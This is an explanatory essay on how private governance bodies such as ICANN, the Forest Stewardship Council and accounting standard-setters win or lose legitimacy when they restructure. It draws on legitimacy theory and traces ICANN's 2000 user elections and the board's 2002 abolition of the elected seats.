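# How private governance bodies gain and lose legitimacy by restructuring

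## What private governance bodies are and why they need legitimacy

A private governance body is an organisation outside the state that makes or applies rules for a field, which others follow even though it has none of a state's powers. These bodies decide which endings an internet address can have, what a forest owner must do before selling timber under a green label, how a listed company reports its profits, and who may edit an encyclopedia article. The executives, accountants, engineers, campaigners and volunteers who run them are not elected in the way a government is.

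Other writers use the term "private governance" more loosely. In a literature review, the Pacific Institute (2013), a US research organisation, used it for any way in which non-state organisations try to run their own affairs, which would include running a chess club. It kept "self-regulation" for firms that regulate their own conduct, singly or in groups. Most of the bodies discussed here go beyond self-regulation, because their rules bind people who had no part in founding them.

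*Field Recognition and the State Prerogative* (Dingwerth, 2017), a study of private sustainability standards, uses political scientist Jessica Green's distinction between delegated and entrepreneurial authority. Some private rule-makers hold delegated authority, which a state has given them, while others hold entrepreneurial authority, meaning that they started making rules on their own initiative and then had to persuade everyone else that this was acceptable.

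### How private rules come to bind

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit founded in 1998. According to ICANN, it coordinates the root zone of the domain name system, which is in effect the master list of every ending such as .com or .org. No treaty gave ICANN this role, and governments have only an advisory committee within it.

No law requires anyone to use that list, either. But almost nobody can reach an ending that isn't on it, so whoever controls the list can set terms.

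ICANN sets them by contract. It signs agreements with registries, the companies that each run a domain ending, and accredits registrars, the companies that sell individual names, according to *What does ICANN do?*, a guide from ICANN At-Large, its branch for ordinary users. A registrar that breaks its agreement can lose its accreditation. In April 2026 ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars, mainly over unpaid fees, as its head of compliance, Hedlund (2026), reported in *Contractual Compliance Report*.

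The same contracts also limit ICANN's power. According to ICANN's *Registrant Rights and Remedies* (2026), ICANN can check that a registrar told a customer when it might suspend a name, but it cannot review the suspension or order the registrar to lift it. Many people seem to expect ICANN to do more. Hedlund classed 93.8 per cent of the complaints that arrived that April as invalid because they concerned matters outside the contracts. The bylaws, as summarised in ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws*, give ICANN no governmental regulatory authority. It is a multi-stakeholder body, which gives formal places to several affected groups, in this case businesses, governments, engineers, civil society and individual users.

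Timber certification relies on customer demand. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) grew out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. When the summit produced no agreement to stop deforestation, businesses, environmentalists and community leaders set out to build a voluntary scheme (FSC US, *Our History*). The FSC was founded in Toronto in 1993, at a meeting of 130 delegates from 26 countries (FSC Africa, *History of FSC*). It writes standards for managing forests, and separate certification bodies check forests and companies against them. Its members vote in three chambers (environmental, social and economic), each with a fixed share of the total vote, however many members it has. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 171.4 million hectares of certified forest, over 1,200 members and 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates, which cover the companies that handle the wood between forest and shop.

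None of those companies has a legal duty to join, but their buyers may expect them to. The furniture company IKEA requires its suppliers to use FSC-certified or recycled wood, as IKEA's *The wood we use* states. By IKEA's own figures, 96.5 per cent of the wood and paper it used in its 2025 financial year was one or the other. A sawmill with no interest of its own in the FSC may therefore need certification to sell wood to IKEA's suppliers. *Can non‐state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) calls such arrangements "non-state market driven" governance, in which the scheme tracks responsibly produced goods along the supply chain and the pressure to comply comes from that chain.

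The FSC has rivals with roots in the industry. One is the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American Forest & Paper Association, a US trade association, launched as a voluntary code of conduct for its members. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program* dates the launch to 1995, while *SFI*, a page from the Canadian industry association FPAC, gives 1994. SFI is now an independent nonprofit covering the United States and Canada, and outside auditors have checked compliance with its standard since 1998.

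PEFC, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, dates from 1999, according to Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area*. It is an alliance of national schemes, and SFI supplies roughly half of its certified forest. PEFC is much larger than the FSC. PEFC (2026) reports 161 million hectares of certified forest in North America, or 54 per cent of its total, which implies a total of nearly 300 million. SFI and PEFC draw on the same market demand as the FSC, but forest owners can choose between labels, so a scheme they find too strict may lose them to a competitor.

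Accounting boards have a public backstop, meaning a government or regulator that can withdraw recognition from a private body, overrule it or replace it. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that began work in 1973, writes the rules companies follow when they report their finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, has the legal power to write those rules itself but recognises the FASB's instead. The FASB's international counterpart, the London-based International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), started in 2001. Its standards bind companies where governments or regulators adopt them, as the European Union and well over a hundred other jurisdictions have.

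The Wikimedia Foundation is a US nonprofit, founded in 2003, that hosts Wikipedia, which volunteers began writing in 2001. The foundation holds the servers, trademarks and donated money. Volunteers write the articles and most of the rules, which they enforce by undoing one another's edits and blocking accounts. Each side would struggle without the other, so it is hard to say who is in charge.

The Frontier Model Forum has the least power of these bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to develop safety practices for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its influence depends on its members' willingness to adopt what they have agreed. It is debatable whether this makes it a rule-maker for the field or a group of firms sharing information.

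### The right to rule, and the belief in it

People may obey a body without thinking that it ought to be in charge. A registrar pays ICANN's fees because it would otherwise go out of business, so its payment doesn't show what it thinks of ICANN. Obedience alone therefore doesn't show that a body is legitimate. Legitimacy has two meanings. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines an institution as legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right.

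People may not recognise a body that has a good claim to make rules, and they may accept one that has no such claim. Suppose that two boards offer labels for sustainably caught fish. On the first, boat crews, coastal villages, conservationists and processors have equal votes, and the board publishes its reasons and sets sensible quotas. This gives it a decent claim to make rules for the fishery, but hardly anyone recognises that claim, and no supermarket wants its label. Three large fleets control the second board, choose its members in private and write quotas that squeeze out small boats. Shoppers trust its label and supermarkets insist on it, even though on most views of fairness the board has no right to make the rules.

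The second board has what philosophers call effective or "de facto" authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes this as authority that claims a right to rule and works because enough people go along with it, whether or not it has that right. The sociologist Max Weber set aside whether an authority has the right to rule and treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. The political theorist David Beetham objected that legitimacy depends on whether people can justify a power relationship by their own beliefs, not on whether they happen to believe in it. His objection applies to the fish label. If shoppers learned who chose the board, many would probably stop trusting it, based on standards they already hold.

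Legitimacy in the normative sense is a lower standard than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argued that people disagree too much about justice for it to be the test of legitimacy, and that withholding support from every unjust institution would be self-defeating, since progress towards justice needs institutions that work. A legitimate institution gives people a "content-independent" reason to comply, one that holds whatever they think of the particular rule. For example, a company acts on such a reason when it opposed a new accounting standard but applies it anyway because the board had the right to decide.

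Buchanan and Keohane were writing mainly about bodies that states create and consent to, such as the World Trade Organization. Private bodies lack that basis in state consent, so the argument that institutions need legitimacy applies to them, if anything, more strongly. The argument starts from the need for coordination. A rule about which side of the road to drive on needs no legitimacy, because few people mind which side it is as long as everyone uses the same one. With forestry, nearly everyone may want some standard, but loggers and conservationists want different ones. Self-interest will hold them to a common standard for a while, but interests shift. Buchanan and Keohane thought support based on moral reasons was likely to last longer. When that support is lost, coordination can fail until the institution changes or another replaces it.

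On the same account, critics who think an institution is legitimate but flawed try to reform it, while those who think it is illegitimate have grounds to reject it outright. Rejecting a private body can mean forest owners switching to another label, volunteers quitting, or a regulator taking back the power to write the rules.

### Where acceptance comes from

Political scientists sort the reasons for accepting a governance body into input, throughput and output. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, set out the three for the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on who takes part and whether decision-makers respond to them. The votes of the FSC's members are an example. Output legitimacy comes from results, as when domain names reliably lead to the right sites. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process between the two, including whether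 decision-makers answer for what they do and whether their procedures are transparent, inclusive and open. An accounting board seeks it through due process, the published steps it must follow before a rule takes effect, such as issuing a draft and inviting comments.

Many scholars assume that good results (output) can make up for limited participation (input), or that wide participation can make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood wrote that good procedure (throughput) cannot make up for bad results or for shutting people out, although bad procedure can cast doubt on both the participation and the results. This matters for any body in trouble because procedure is usually the easiest thing to improve. For example, a board can publish its minutes next month without giving up any votes.

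The input part of the scheme is harder to apply to private bodies than to the European Union. The Union has citizens, and one can count how many of them voted. ICANN's equivalent of citizens is much less clear. They might be the companies that sign its contracts, the owners of domain names, or everyone who uses the internet, and each answer would produce a different board.

Private bodies argue for their own legitimacy in a mixture of these terms. Dingwerth found that sustainability schemes make four kinds of claim: that they help to solve a problem, keep making progress, give firms legal certainty, and decide democratically. He also noticed that their annual reports regularly include growth rates. The FSC's report for 2025, for example, lists a 7.4 per cent rise in certified area and a 6.6 per cent rise in chain-of-custody certificates. Such figures measure how far a scheme reaches. They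 are weaker evidence that its forests are in better condition, and they do not show whether the people who live in those forests think the FSC should be making the rules.

### Redesign and control

Restructuring means a formal change in who holds seats, votes, vetoes, money or the power to appoint. An example is giving users a third of the votes on a board that only firms used to elect. Renaming the body or adding a round of consultation is not restructuring, because neither changes who holds the votes.

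Incumbents are the founders, funders, staff or member groups that hold most power before a restructuring, such as a trade association that started a certification scheme and still pays for it. Entrenchment is a redesign that leaves their control intact or makes it harder to challenge. For example, a board might add seats for the public but also require the founders' consent to any later change to the bylaws. Capture is control of a rule-maker by the interests it exists to restrain, as when banks choose the people who decide how banks must report their losses.

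Entrenchment can happen without capture. If the environmentalists who founded a forest scheme refuse to give up their veto, they have entrenched themselves, but loggers have not captured the scheme. Whether the veto is bad depends on how the founders use it and who else has a claim to a say.

When people redesign a private governance body after a crisis over its right to decide, they may shift power without winning acceptance from those affected, or the reverse. Bylaws, vote shares, budgets and whose proposals later succeed show whether power shifted. Acceptance has to be measured separately, through surveys, experiments and whether people stay when they could leave. If people accept a redesign that shifted no power, the incumbents are safer than they were before the crisis.

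## Theories of how redesign wins acceptance or protects incumbents

Some scholars ask why the people subject to a body's rules accept it, while others ask how the people who run the body stay in charge. Their theories often predict different results from the same redesign, so a case history can support one theory and count against another.

To see how the theories differ, suppose five manufacturers set up a board to write safety standards for bicycle helmets, and shops begin to ask for its label.

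### Why people accept a body

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman 1995) divides sociological legitimacy into pragmatic, moral and cognitive forms. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a manufacturer supports a helmet standards board because the board's label sells helmets. Moral legitimacy comes from approval, as when a cyclists' association thinks the board's crash tests are honest. Cognitive legitimacy comes from taking a body for granted, as when a shopper has never wondered who sets helmet standards.

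Pragmatic legitimacy is probably the least durable form and cognitive legitimacy the most, according to Black (2008) in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, a study of rule-making in which several organisations share authority. If so, a redesign that wins a group's support through commercial advantages should keep that support only while the advantages last, whereas one that the group thinks is right should keep it through at least some decisions that go against the group. Until the group loses a vote, it may be impossible to tell why it supports the redesign.

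A body can also have different kinds of support from different people. Black pointed out that some suppliers follow the FSC's rules out of self-interest, but they benefit only because consumers approve of the FSC on moral grounds. If consumers stopped approving of it, those suppliers would lose their reason to comply.

Ashforth and Gibbs (1990), in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, warned that organisations that pursue legitimacy risk "protesting too much" and looking manipulative. A distrusted body may therefore do itself more harm by advertising a reform heavily than by making it quietly.

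The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from good procedure. Schmidt also argued, in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), that good procedure cannot replace the other two. If so, cyclists who object that manufacturers hold every seat on a board that sets helmet standards will not settle for published minutes. Good results might keep them quiet for years, until helmets that passed the board's tests began to crack and people asked who had chosen its members.

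The psychologist Tom Tyler, by contrast, found that people could accept an authority without sharing in its power. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Those who thought the procedures fair were more willing to accept the authorities' right to decide, even when they had not got what they wanted. If people judge private bodies in the same way, due process could give incumbents an easy way to win a good deal of acceptance without sharing votes or power. Schmidt could still be right that good procedure gives an unrepresentative body no better claim to rule.

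Bernstein and Cashore focused more on how acceptance grows over time. Their 2007 paper, reprinted in the Munk School of Global Affairs' *Munk Monitor Spring 2011* (2011), draws on more than 230 interviews, mostly about forestry, and divides the development of a certification scheme into three phases.

The first firms to join already come close to meeting the standard, so joining costs them little. Collins Pine, an Oregon timber company that wanted to set itself apart from heavily criticised competitors, was an early supporter of the FSC. Such members do little to change practices in most forests, so in the second phase the scheme has to attract firms that would find compliance expensive. These firms want easier rules, while campaigners, who have seen that some companies can meet the existing rules, want stricter ones. Rival schemes appear, and the two sides may move further from agreement.

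Members of a scheme may also learn from each other. Most leading environmental groups at first opposed certifying timber plantations, but long discussions persuaded activists that fast-growing plantations could reduce the demand for wood from elsewhere. Bernstein and Cashore thought that enough learning might bring a scheme to a third phase, in which members argue about what the rules should be rather than whether to belong. This would require forums where each side could challenge the other's evidence, and enough influence for weaker members to feel that the decisions were partly theirs.

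No scheme had reached the third phase by 2007, and the paper develops a theory but does not test it. It does suggest that a redesign can be tested by what the losers of the next argument do. They should stay and keep arguing inside the organisation if the redesign has given weaker groups real influence. If they leave to found a competing label, the scheme is still in the second phase.

How much a private body must do to justify its authority may depend on when it starts and whether its field already has public rules. Dingwerth found that early sustainability schemes relied heavily on claims to be democratic, because private rule-making was new and people asked who had authorised these organisations to do it. Later founders faced less suspicion. Where governments already had rules, a private scheme could present itself as helping to meet goals that states had agreed. Pioneers in fields without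 public rules should therefore face the most pressure to share votes.

### Why it is hard to please everyone

A governance body may need acceptance from groups that want opposite things. Helmet manufacturers, for example, may trust only a board of engineers, while cyclists want cyclists on it. If the number of seats is fixed, each seat given to a cyclist leaves one fewer for an engineer. Black called this a legitimacy dilemma, in which whatever wins over one group alienates another.

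Allies make demands in exchange for their support. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards against money laundering. In return, it had to stop publishing blacklists of countries that did not comply, because neither institution would accept them. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell, whom Black cited, thought that ICANN had tried to satisfy so many different demands that it ended up with little legitimacy from anyone. If this pattern is common, one has to ask separately whether a redesign worked for each group.

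Black expected bodies to resist a demand when they depend little on the group making it, when the group cannot put pressure on them, and when few others share its view. Black also expected resistance when a demand conflicts with a body's own aims, would limit its future choices or has uncertain consequences. One example was the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks and at the time consisted of supervisors from the G10, a group of rich countries. Black suggested that the committee could refuse to admit China and India because it did not need them and few of the people it listened to thought they belonged.

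In 2009, a year after Black's article appeared, the committee admitted China and India. The case for including them had hardly changed, but there had been a financial crisis, and the leaders of the G20, to which both countries belong, had called for the bodies that set financial standards to review their membership. Black's reasoning implies that outsiders win seats when incumbents come to need them. The 2009 admissions fit that explanation better than the idea that bodies share power when someone gives them a good reason.

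Kristina Tamm Hallström and Magnus Boström argued in *Transnational Multi-Stakeholder Standardization* (2010) that multi-stakeholder bodies remain fragile even when every group is represented. They studied the FSC, the Marine Stewardship Council (a similar scheme for fisheries) and the International Organization for Standardization's work on social responsibility. These bodies owe much of their authority to the range of groups taking part, so a group can seriously damage them by leaving. Someone also has to decide which groups count and who belongs in each, such as whether a forest owner with a few hectares is a business or a local resident. Groups with equal votes can still have unequal money, staff and time. A new voting system is therefore likely to shift disputes to membership categories and funding rather than end them.

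### Why the same people tend to stay in charge

Outsiders who win seats may gain less than they expected. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats. These parties were among the firmest believers in democracy at the time, yet small groups of leaders ran them. Michels concluded that every large organisation ends up run this way, and called this the iron law of oligarchy.

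Michels's explanation starts with the party's need for full-time officials. They learn the procedures, prepare the meetings and control the party's newspapers, while ordinary members have other jobs and are often grateful that someone else is doing the work. The officials come to depend on their posts and put the organisation's survival ahead of its original aims. On the helmet board, four new members from cyclists' groups might find that permanent staff choose the agenda and write every draft, so that the new members vote mostly on other people's proposals.

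The iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two organised parties regularly voted each other out of office. The case suggests that new seats do little to weaken incumbents unless the people who fill them have their own organisation and money.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why outsiders often lack both. Suppose a weaker crash test would save each of the five helmet manufacturers $1 million and cost each of ten million cyclists $1. The cyclists would lose $10 million, twice what the manufacturers would gain. But a manufacturer with $1 million at stake will pay for a lobbyist, while no cyclist will spend a weekend writing to the board to save a dollar, especially when each can hope that somebody else will.

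George Stigler, another economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation and use it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. He was writing about state regulation, but private bodies seem at least as exposed to capture, since the industry often funds them and supplies their experts. If Olson and Stigler are right, inviting more public comment will mostly bring in more comments from companies, and adding seats for the public will change few decisions unless someone also pays for the time and expertise of the people who fill them.

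An industry's support for a rule, or its influence over it, does not prove capture. The rule may also be good for the public, and the industry's engineers may simply know the most about the product, such as helmets. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that scholars diagnose capture too readily. To establish it, one has to show what the public interest required, that the rule departed from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry worked to bring this about.

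### The forms that change can take

Mahoney and Thelen (2012), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, described four ways in which institutions change: displacement, layering, drift and conversion.

Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. The helmet manufacturers might scrap their bylaws and set up a board that cyclists, hospitals and manufacturers elect together. Displacement can also be slow, as when a rival board wins over one manufacturer after another.

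Layering adds new rules on top of old ones or alongside them. The manufacturers might keep their five seats and their veto but create a cyclists' council that comments on every draft. Even additions that may look trivial can build up. The council might later gain the right to delay a draft, and then a budget for its own crash tests.

Drift happens when circumstances change the effect of rules and nobody updates them. Suppose the bylaws give a vote to every manufacturer with a factory in the country. If production moves abroad until only two manufacturers have factories there, those two elect the whole board.

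Under conversion, too, the wording stays the same, but people use it for a new purpose. The bylaws might let the chair make "urgent corrections" without a vote, a power the founders meant for fixing misprints. A later chair could then use it to rewrite the crash test.

Drift and conversion leave the formal rules unchanged, so they are not restructuring, but either can undo a restructuring. A reformed board may have the seats its designers intended and still come under the control of two firms.

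Mahoney and Thelen linked the form of change to whether defenders of the old arrangement can block change and to how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

| | Rules leave little room for interpretation | Rules leave much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

Where founders hold a veto and the bylaws are precise, reformers will probably get mostly new councils and committees beside an intact core. These additions may entrench the founders, but not always. Mahoney and Thelen described "subversives", who follow an institution's rules while hoping to replace it, and so often promote layering. A cyclist who wants to end the manufacturers' control might welcome a weak council as a foothold, though it may take years to see whether it was one.

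### Why survival does not prove legitimacy

A body's survival through a crisis is weak evidence that people accept it, as Mahoney and Thelen's account of the British House of Lords shows. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish this chamber of aristocrats and had several opportunities to do so. Instead, governments of different parties cut its powers in 1911, added members with lifetime seats in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around the end of the century. The chamber's survival through these changes doesn't show that voters thought aristocrats had a right to make law.

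The people Mahoney and Thelen called "opportunists" may be part of the explanation. They have no strong wish to keep an institution, but fighting it is difficult, so they use it as best they can. By not opposing it, they help its defenders.

An unpopular private body can survive for other reasons too. Companies may have no real alternative, as with ICANN, or a regulator may require them to follow the body's rules, as with accounting standards. Conversely, a body that most people think is fair may close because nobody will pay for it.

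Better evidence of legitimacy comes from people who stay when staying is hard and they could leave. Suppose a helmet manufacturer votes against a tougher crash test and loses. It could sell under a rival label, but it rebuilds its production line to pass the new test. This is stronger evidence than ten years in which the board asked nothing difficult of anyone. It still isn't proof, because the manufacturer may have decided that the label was worth the money, so researchers also have to ask people for their reasons. Where nobody can leave, as with ICANN, behaviour shows very little, and researchers have to rely more on surveys of what people believe.

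### Four questions for every redesign

1. What triggered it? Botzem and Hofmann (2008), in *Transnational Institution Building as Public-Private Interaction*, compared internet addresses with international accounting standards and found that control in both fields swung back and forth between private and public hands. Governments offered private bodies recognition in return for political concessions. The trigger usually shows whose support the incumbents were afraid of losing, and if Black is right, that group should do best out of the new design.

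2. Who drew it up? Incumbents who write the new rules can decide which options anyone gets to consider. An outside author is no guarantee of independence if the incumbents chose the author or could reject the result.

3. Which seats, vetoes or money moved? In 2005 Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, began to require outside checks on whether companies met its standards. Bernstein and Cashore noted that the industry kept control of how the programme was run. The checks may have been worth having, but they gave nobody else a vote.

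4. What later dispute tested it? New bylaws show only what the designers promised. The test comes when the new members want something that the old ones would pay to prevent. If no such dispute has happened yet, it is too early to say whether power moved.

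## ICANN, from user elections to the end of US government oversight

ICANN's board makes the final decision on nearly everything the organization does, so disputes over ICANN's design since 1998 have mostly been about who can overrule the board. The founding plan promised internet users half the board's seats. Users elected directors to five of them only once, in 2000, and in 2002 the board voted to abolish those seats. The US government gave up its supervision of ICANN in stages, ending in 2016, when ICANN's constituent groups gained formal powers to reject the board's budgets and remove its members.

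### A promise of half the board

Before ICANN, the US government controlled the domain name system through contractors. In 1998 it decided to hand the system to a private nonprofit. On 21 November, according to ICANN's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Department of Commerce* (1998), the board authorised two of its leaders, Michael Roberts and Esther Dyson, to negotiate the agreement under which the department would supervise ICANN.

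Nobody had elected ICANN's first board. *A Structural Overview* (2000) describes a planned board of 19 directors. Internet users who signed up as "At Large" members would elect nine of them to replace the nine initial directors, who all had to leave by September 2000. Three "supporting organisations", made up of technical bodies, companies and other groups with a stake in names and addresses, would choose another nine, and ICANN's president would take the last seat.

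The founders had not wanted the user seats. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, reported in *ICANN, Inc* (Mueller, 2009) that Jon Postel, the engineer who had run the address system, and Joe Sims, ICANN's lawyer, were hostile to an elected board. The Commerce Department insisted on a membership that would elect half the board, so the promise to users depended on the department's continued insistence. ICANN could also avoid keeping the promise because the bylaws covered the possibility that the board would find no "workable" membership structure, as ICANN reminded the department in a letter in November 1998.

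ICANN scaled back its promise of user elections before anyone voted. In November 1999 the board favoured letting users elect only a council, which would then choose the directors. Campaign groups objected at the next meeting, in Cairo in March 2000, and the board agreed to direct elections for five seats, according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*. Four of the initial directors stayed on into 2002 in the seats that users did not get to fill.

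Under ICANN's *Bylaws* (2000), the voters were called members but were not members as California's nonprofit law defines them. That law gives members some voting rights that a board can't remove without their consent. ICANN's voters had no such protection, so the board could end the elections on its own.

### The 2000 election

ICANN had planned for 5,000 to 10,000 members, but more than 158,000 people applied, and others were turned away near the deadline because the system was overloaded. Applicants had to provide email and postal addresses, then activate their memberships with a code sent by post. Fewer than half activated their memberships. The table uses figures from ICANN (2000), whose registration counts were preliminary.

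| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Turnout | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40.5% | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46.2% | Masanobu Katoh |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48.1% | Andy Mueller-Maguhn |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39.3% | Ivan Moura Campos |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32.3% | Karl Auerbach |
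| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44.5% | |

Each region elected one director, so an African vote carried about 136 times the weight of an Asian one. The Carter Center, which observed the election, explained that the supporting organisations had chosen their nine directors without regard to geography, so the board's geographic diversity depended entirely on the users' seats. The committee that designed the election expected a later worldwide vote for the other four seats to restore some balance, but that vote never took place.

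Mueller-Maguhn and Auerbach had been outspoken critics of ICANN's management before they won. Auerbach later had to sue ICANN in a California court to see its financial records, even though he was one of its directors.

Observers thought the election had gone fairly well for a first attempt. The Carter Center called it largely open, competitive and transparent, but said the weak registration system made it virtually impossible to judge the integrity of the voters' list. *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001), a report by an independent team of researchers and campaigners called the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, found that people in every region widely saw the election as legitimate, given its rules. The team also worried that publicity drives in Japan and Germany, with little elsewhere, could let one country capture a region's seat. As a remedy, it recommended giving users more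 representation, with at least as many directors as the supporting organisations chose, which then meant nine.

ICANN's own study committee, led by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, was more cautious. In November 2001 it proposed that domain name holders elect six directors. Neither study recommended abolishing elected directors.

### Lynn's case that the structure could not work

In February 2002 Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president, recommended restructuring the organisation in his *President's Report: The Case for Reform*. The report argued that ICANN was failing because it had too little participation from the organisations it depended on, too much process and too little money.

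Most of the 243 registries that ran country endings such as .uk and .de had no agreement with ICANN, and neither did most operators of the root servers, the machines that direct computers to each ending. ICANN could not make any of them follow common rules. Its only real means of pressure was to ask the US government to replace a registry, which might have disrupted a whole country's internet addresses. Large companies that relied on the internet mostly stayed away, and Lynn thought many of them saw ICANN as a debating society. He also estimated that ICANN needed three to five times its existing budget.

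Lynn called the user elections "fatally flawed". There is no global electoral roll and no reliable way to check people's identities online, so a small group could sign up enough supporters to capture a seat. Three years of argument about elections had also used up much of ICANN's time and money without producing agreement. Lynn thought governments, for all their faults, had a better claim to speak for the public than a few thousand self-selected people.

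The report therefore proposed a board of 15 trustees. Governments would select five, who could not be officials with policymaking jobs, and a nominating committee would find five more. The other five would be the president and the chairs of four internal councils and committees. Trustees could deliberate in private, and an ombudsman would replace the planned panel for independent review of the board's decisions.

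Lynn was right that the electorate was tiny. By one estimate there were 375 million internet users in 2000, and fewer than one in 10,000 voted. But a nominating committee is far smaller, so the same objection applies to it. The registries' refusal to sign contracts, the first problem on Lynn's list, had little to do with whether users elected five directors. Abolishing the elections would save money and avoid arguments, but it would give the registries no new reason to cooperate.

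### How the board abolished the elected seats

The board turned away from elections at a meeting in Accra on 14 March 2002. Mueller-Maguhn moved that any reform must include a way to elect or select successors to the users' directors. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) records that the motion lost by 5 votes to 12. Jonathan Cohen, who opposed it, thought the seats were very unlikely to lapse without replacements. A motion to extend the elected directors' terms until the reform was finished also lost, by 3 to 13. The board then resolved, by 14 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, that it was not persuaded that global elections were the best way to represent the public.

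The elected directors were divided. Katoh and Campos voted against guaranteeing successors to their own seats. Campos argued that people needed ways to take part in ICANN's work before they voted, and that voting without participation was at best a smokescreen. Only Auerbach voted against the main resolution.

According to ICANN, a committee of three directors drew up the new design: Alejandro Pisanty, Lyman Chapin and Quaynor, the director whom African users had elected. ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002) records that the full board adopted their outline in June and asked them to consider an advisory committee for users. Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform* reports that supporters of the elections were angry that this committee would have no vote.

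The board held its final vote in Shanghai on 31 October 2002. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 31 October 2002* (2002) give the result as 15 to 3, with Auerbach, Mueller-Maguhn and Robert Blokzijl against. Blokzijl, whom users had not elected, objected that ICANN should first settle its differences with the address registries and other technical bodies. Katoh, Campos and Quaynor voted in favour. The new bylaws took effect on 15 December. Under them, a nominating committee would choose eight directors, the supporting organisations would choose six, and the president would be the fifteenth.

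Critics thought the board was getting rid of its challengers. The law professor Michael Froomkin told Wagner (2002), in *Some Say ICANN Loses Legitimacy*, that ICANN's insiders had put themselves in charge of choosing their successors. Auerbach (2002), in *Diary*, complained that the plan did nothing about the board's failure to restrain ICANN's management or about its lack of accountability to the public. Lynn told reporters that the changes would make ICANN more efficient and better connected to its community, according to CRN's *Internet Regulatory Body Adopts Governance Changes*.

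Three of the five elected directors voted for the new design, which makes it hard to see the change as simply a purge. Whatever the motive, the new board had no directors elected by users, and the board had made the change without asking those users.

Cutting the elected seats from nine to five in 2000 may have mattered more than anything said in Shanghai. Changing the bylaws took 12 votes, and 18 directors voted. The five elected directors could criticise the board in public, but they could not have stopped the change even if they had all opposed it, because the other 13 had enough votes to pass it. Nine directors voting together could have blocked it.

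Other groups did better. Governments did not get the five trustees Lynn had proposed, but the board accepted many of their advisory committee's requests. The board had to consult governments on public policy, try to reach a solution when it disagreed with their advice, and give reasons if it went ahead anyway.

The country registries could credibly threaten to leave. In Shanghai they resolved to plan an independent system for managing the root entries, in case talks with ICANN failed. They soon got their own supporting organisation, with two seats on ICANN's board. Peter Dengate Thrush, one of their spokesmen in Shanghai, became ICANN's chairman in 2007.

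Black's account of resistance would predict this. ICANN needed governments and registries, which could hurt it by withdrawing their support, but it could manage without the 34,035 voters. Kesan and Gallo, in *Pondering the Politics of Private Procedures*, likewise concluded that the reform preserved the power of those already in place and was the politically feasible option rather than the most efficient one.

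### Was it a failed experiment?

In *The End of the Experiment*, Palfrey (2004) argued that ICANN had tried to earn legitimacy first through openness and then through representation, and had failed at both.

To test ICANN's openness, John Palfrey and colleagues reviewed about 100,000 messages posted to its public forums and mailing lists between 1998 and 2003. For four decisions, they coded comments as for, against or off-topic, taking random samples where there were more than 400. They then compared the balance of opinion with what the board did.

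The board's decisions did not match public comments well. In 2000 it approved a proposal for the .biz ending that had drawn more negative than positive comments, but passed over .geo and .dir, which had met the basic requirements and drawn mostly favourable comments. In 2002 it approved a waiting-list service from VeriSign, the company that runs .com, although commenters overwhelmingly opposed it, as did ICANN's own council on domain names. Commenters were also almost unanimously against Lynn's reforms. Comments may have played a minor part in the choice of a new operator for .org, but there were few of them. In general, advice from technical reviewers and the supporting organisations predicted the board's decisions better than public comments did.

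This is decent evidence that commenting on the forums gave users little influence. As Palfrey acknowledged, it doesn't show that the board decided badly, because people who post on a forum are not a representative sample of internet users. The forums were also only one way to take part, and people who worked through a supporting organisation may have had more influence.

The verdict on representation is less well supported. Palfrey called ICANN a "semidemocracy", with a minority of elected directors on a board that others controlled. Such a body might hold elections mainly to placate its critics and then drop them once they became inconvenient. This fits what happened, but it is a criticism of how few seats users received, not of the election itself, which produced five directors whom hardly anyone disputed. The board ended the experiment after one vote for a quarter of its seats, so it is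 unknown whether a board with nine elected directors would have worked.

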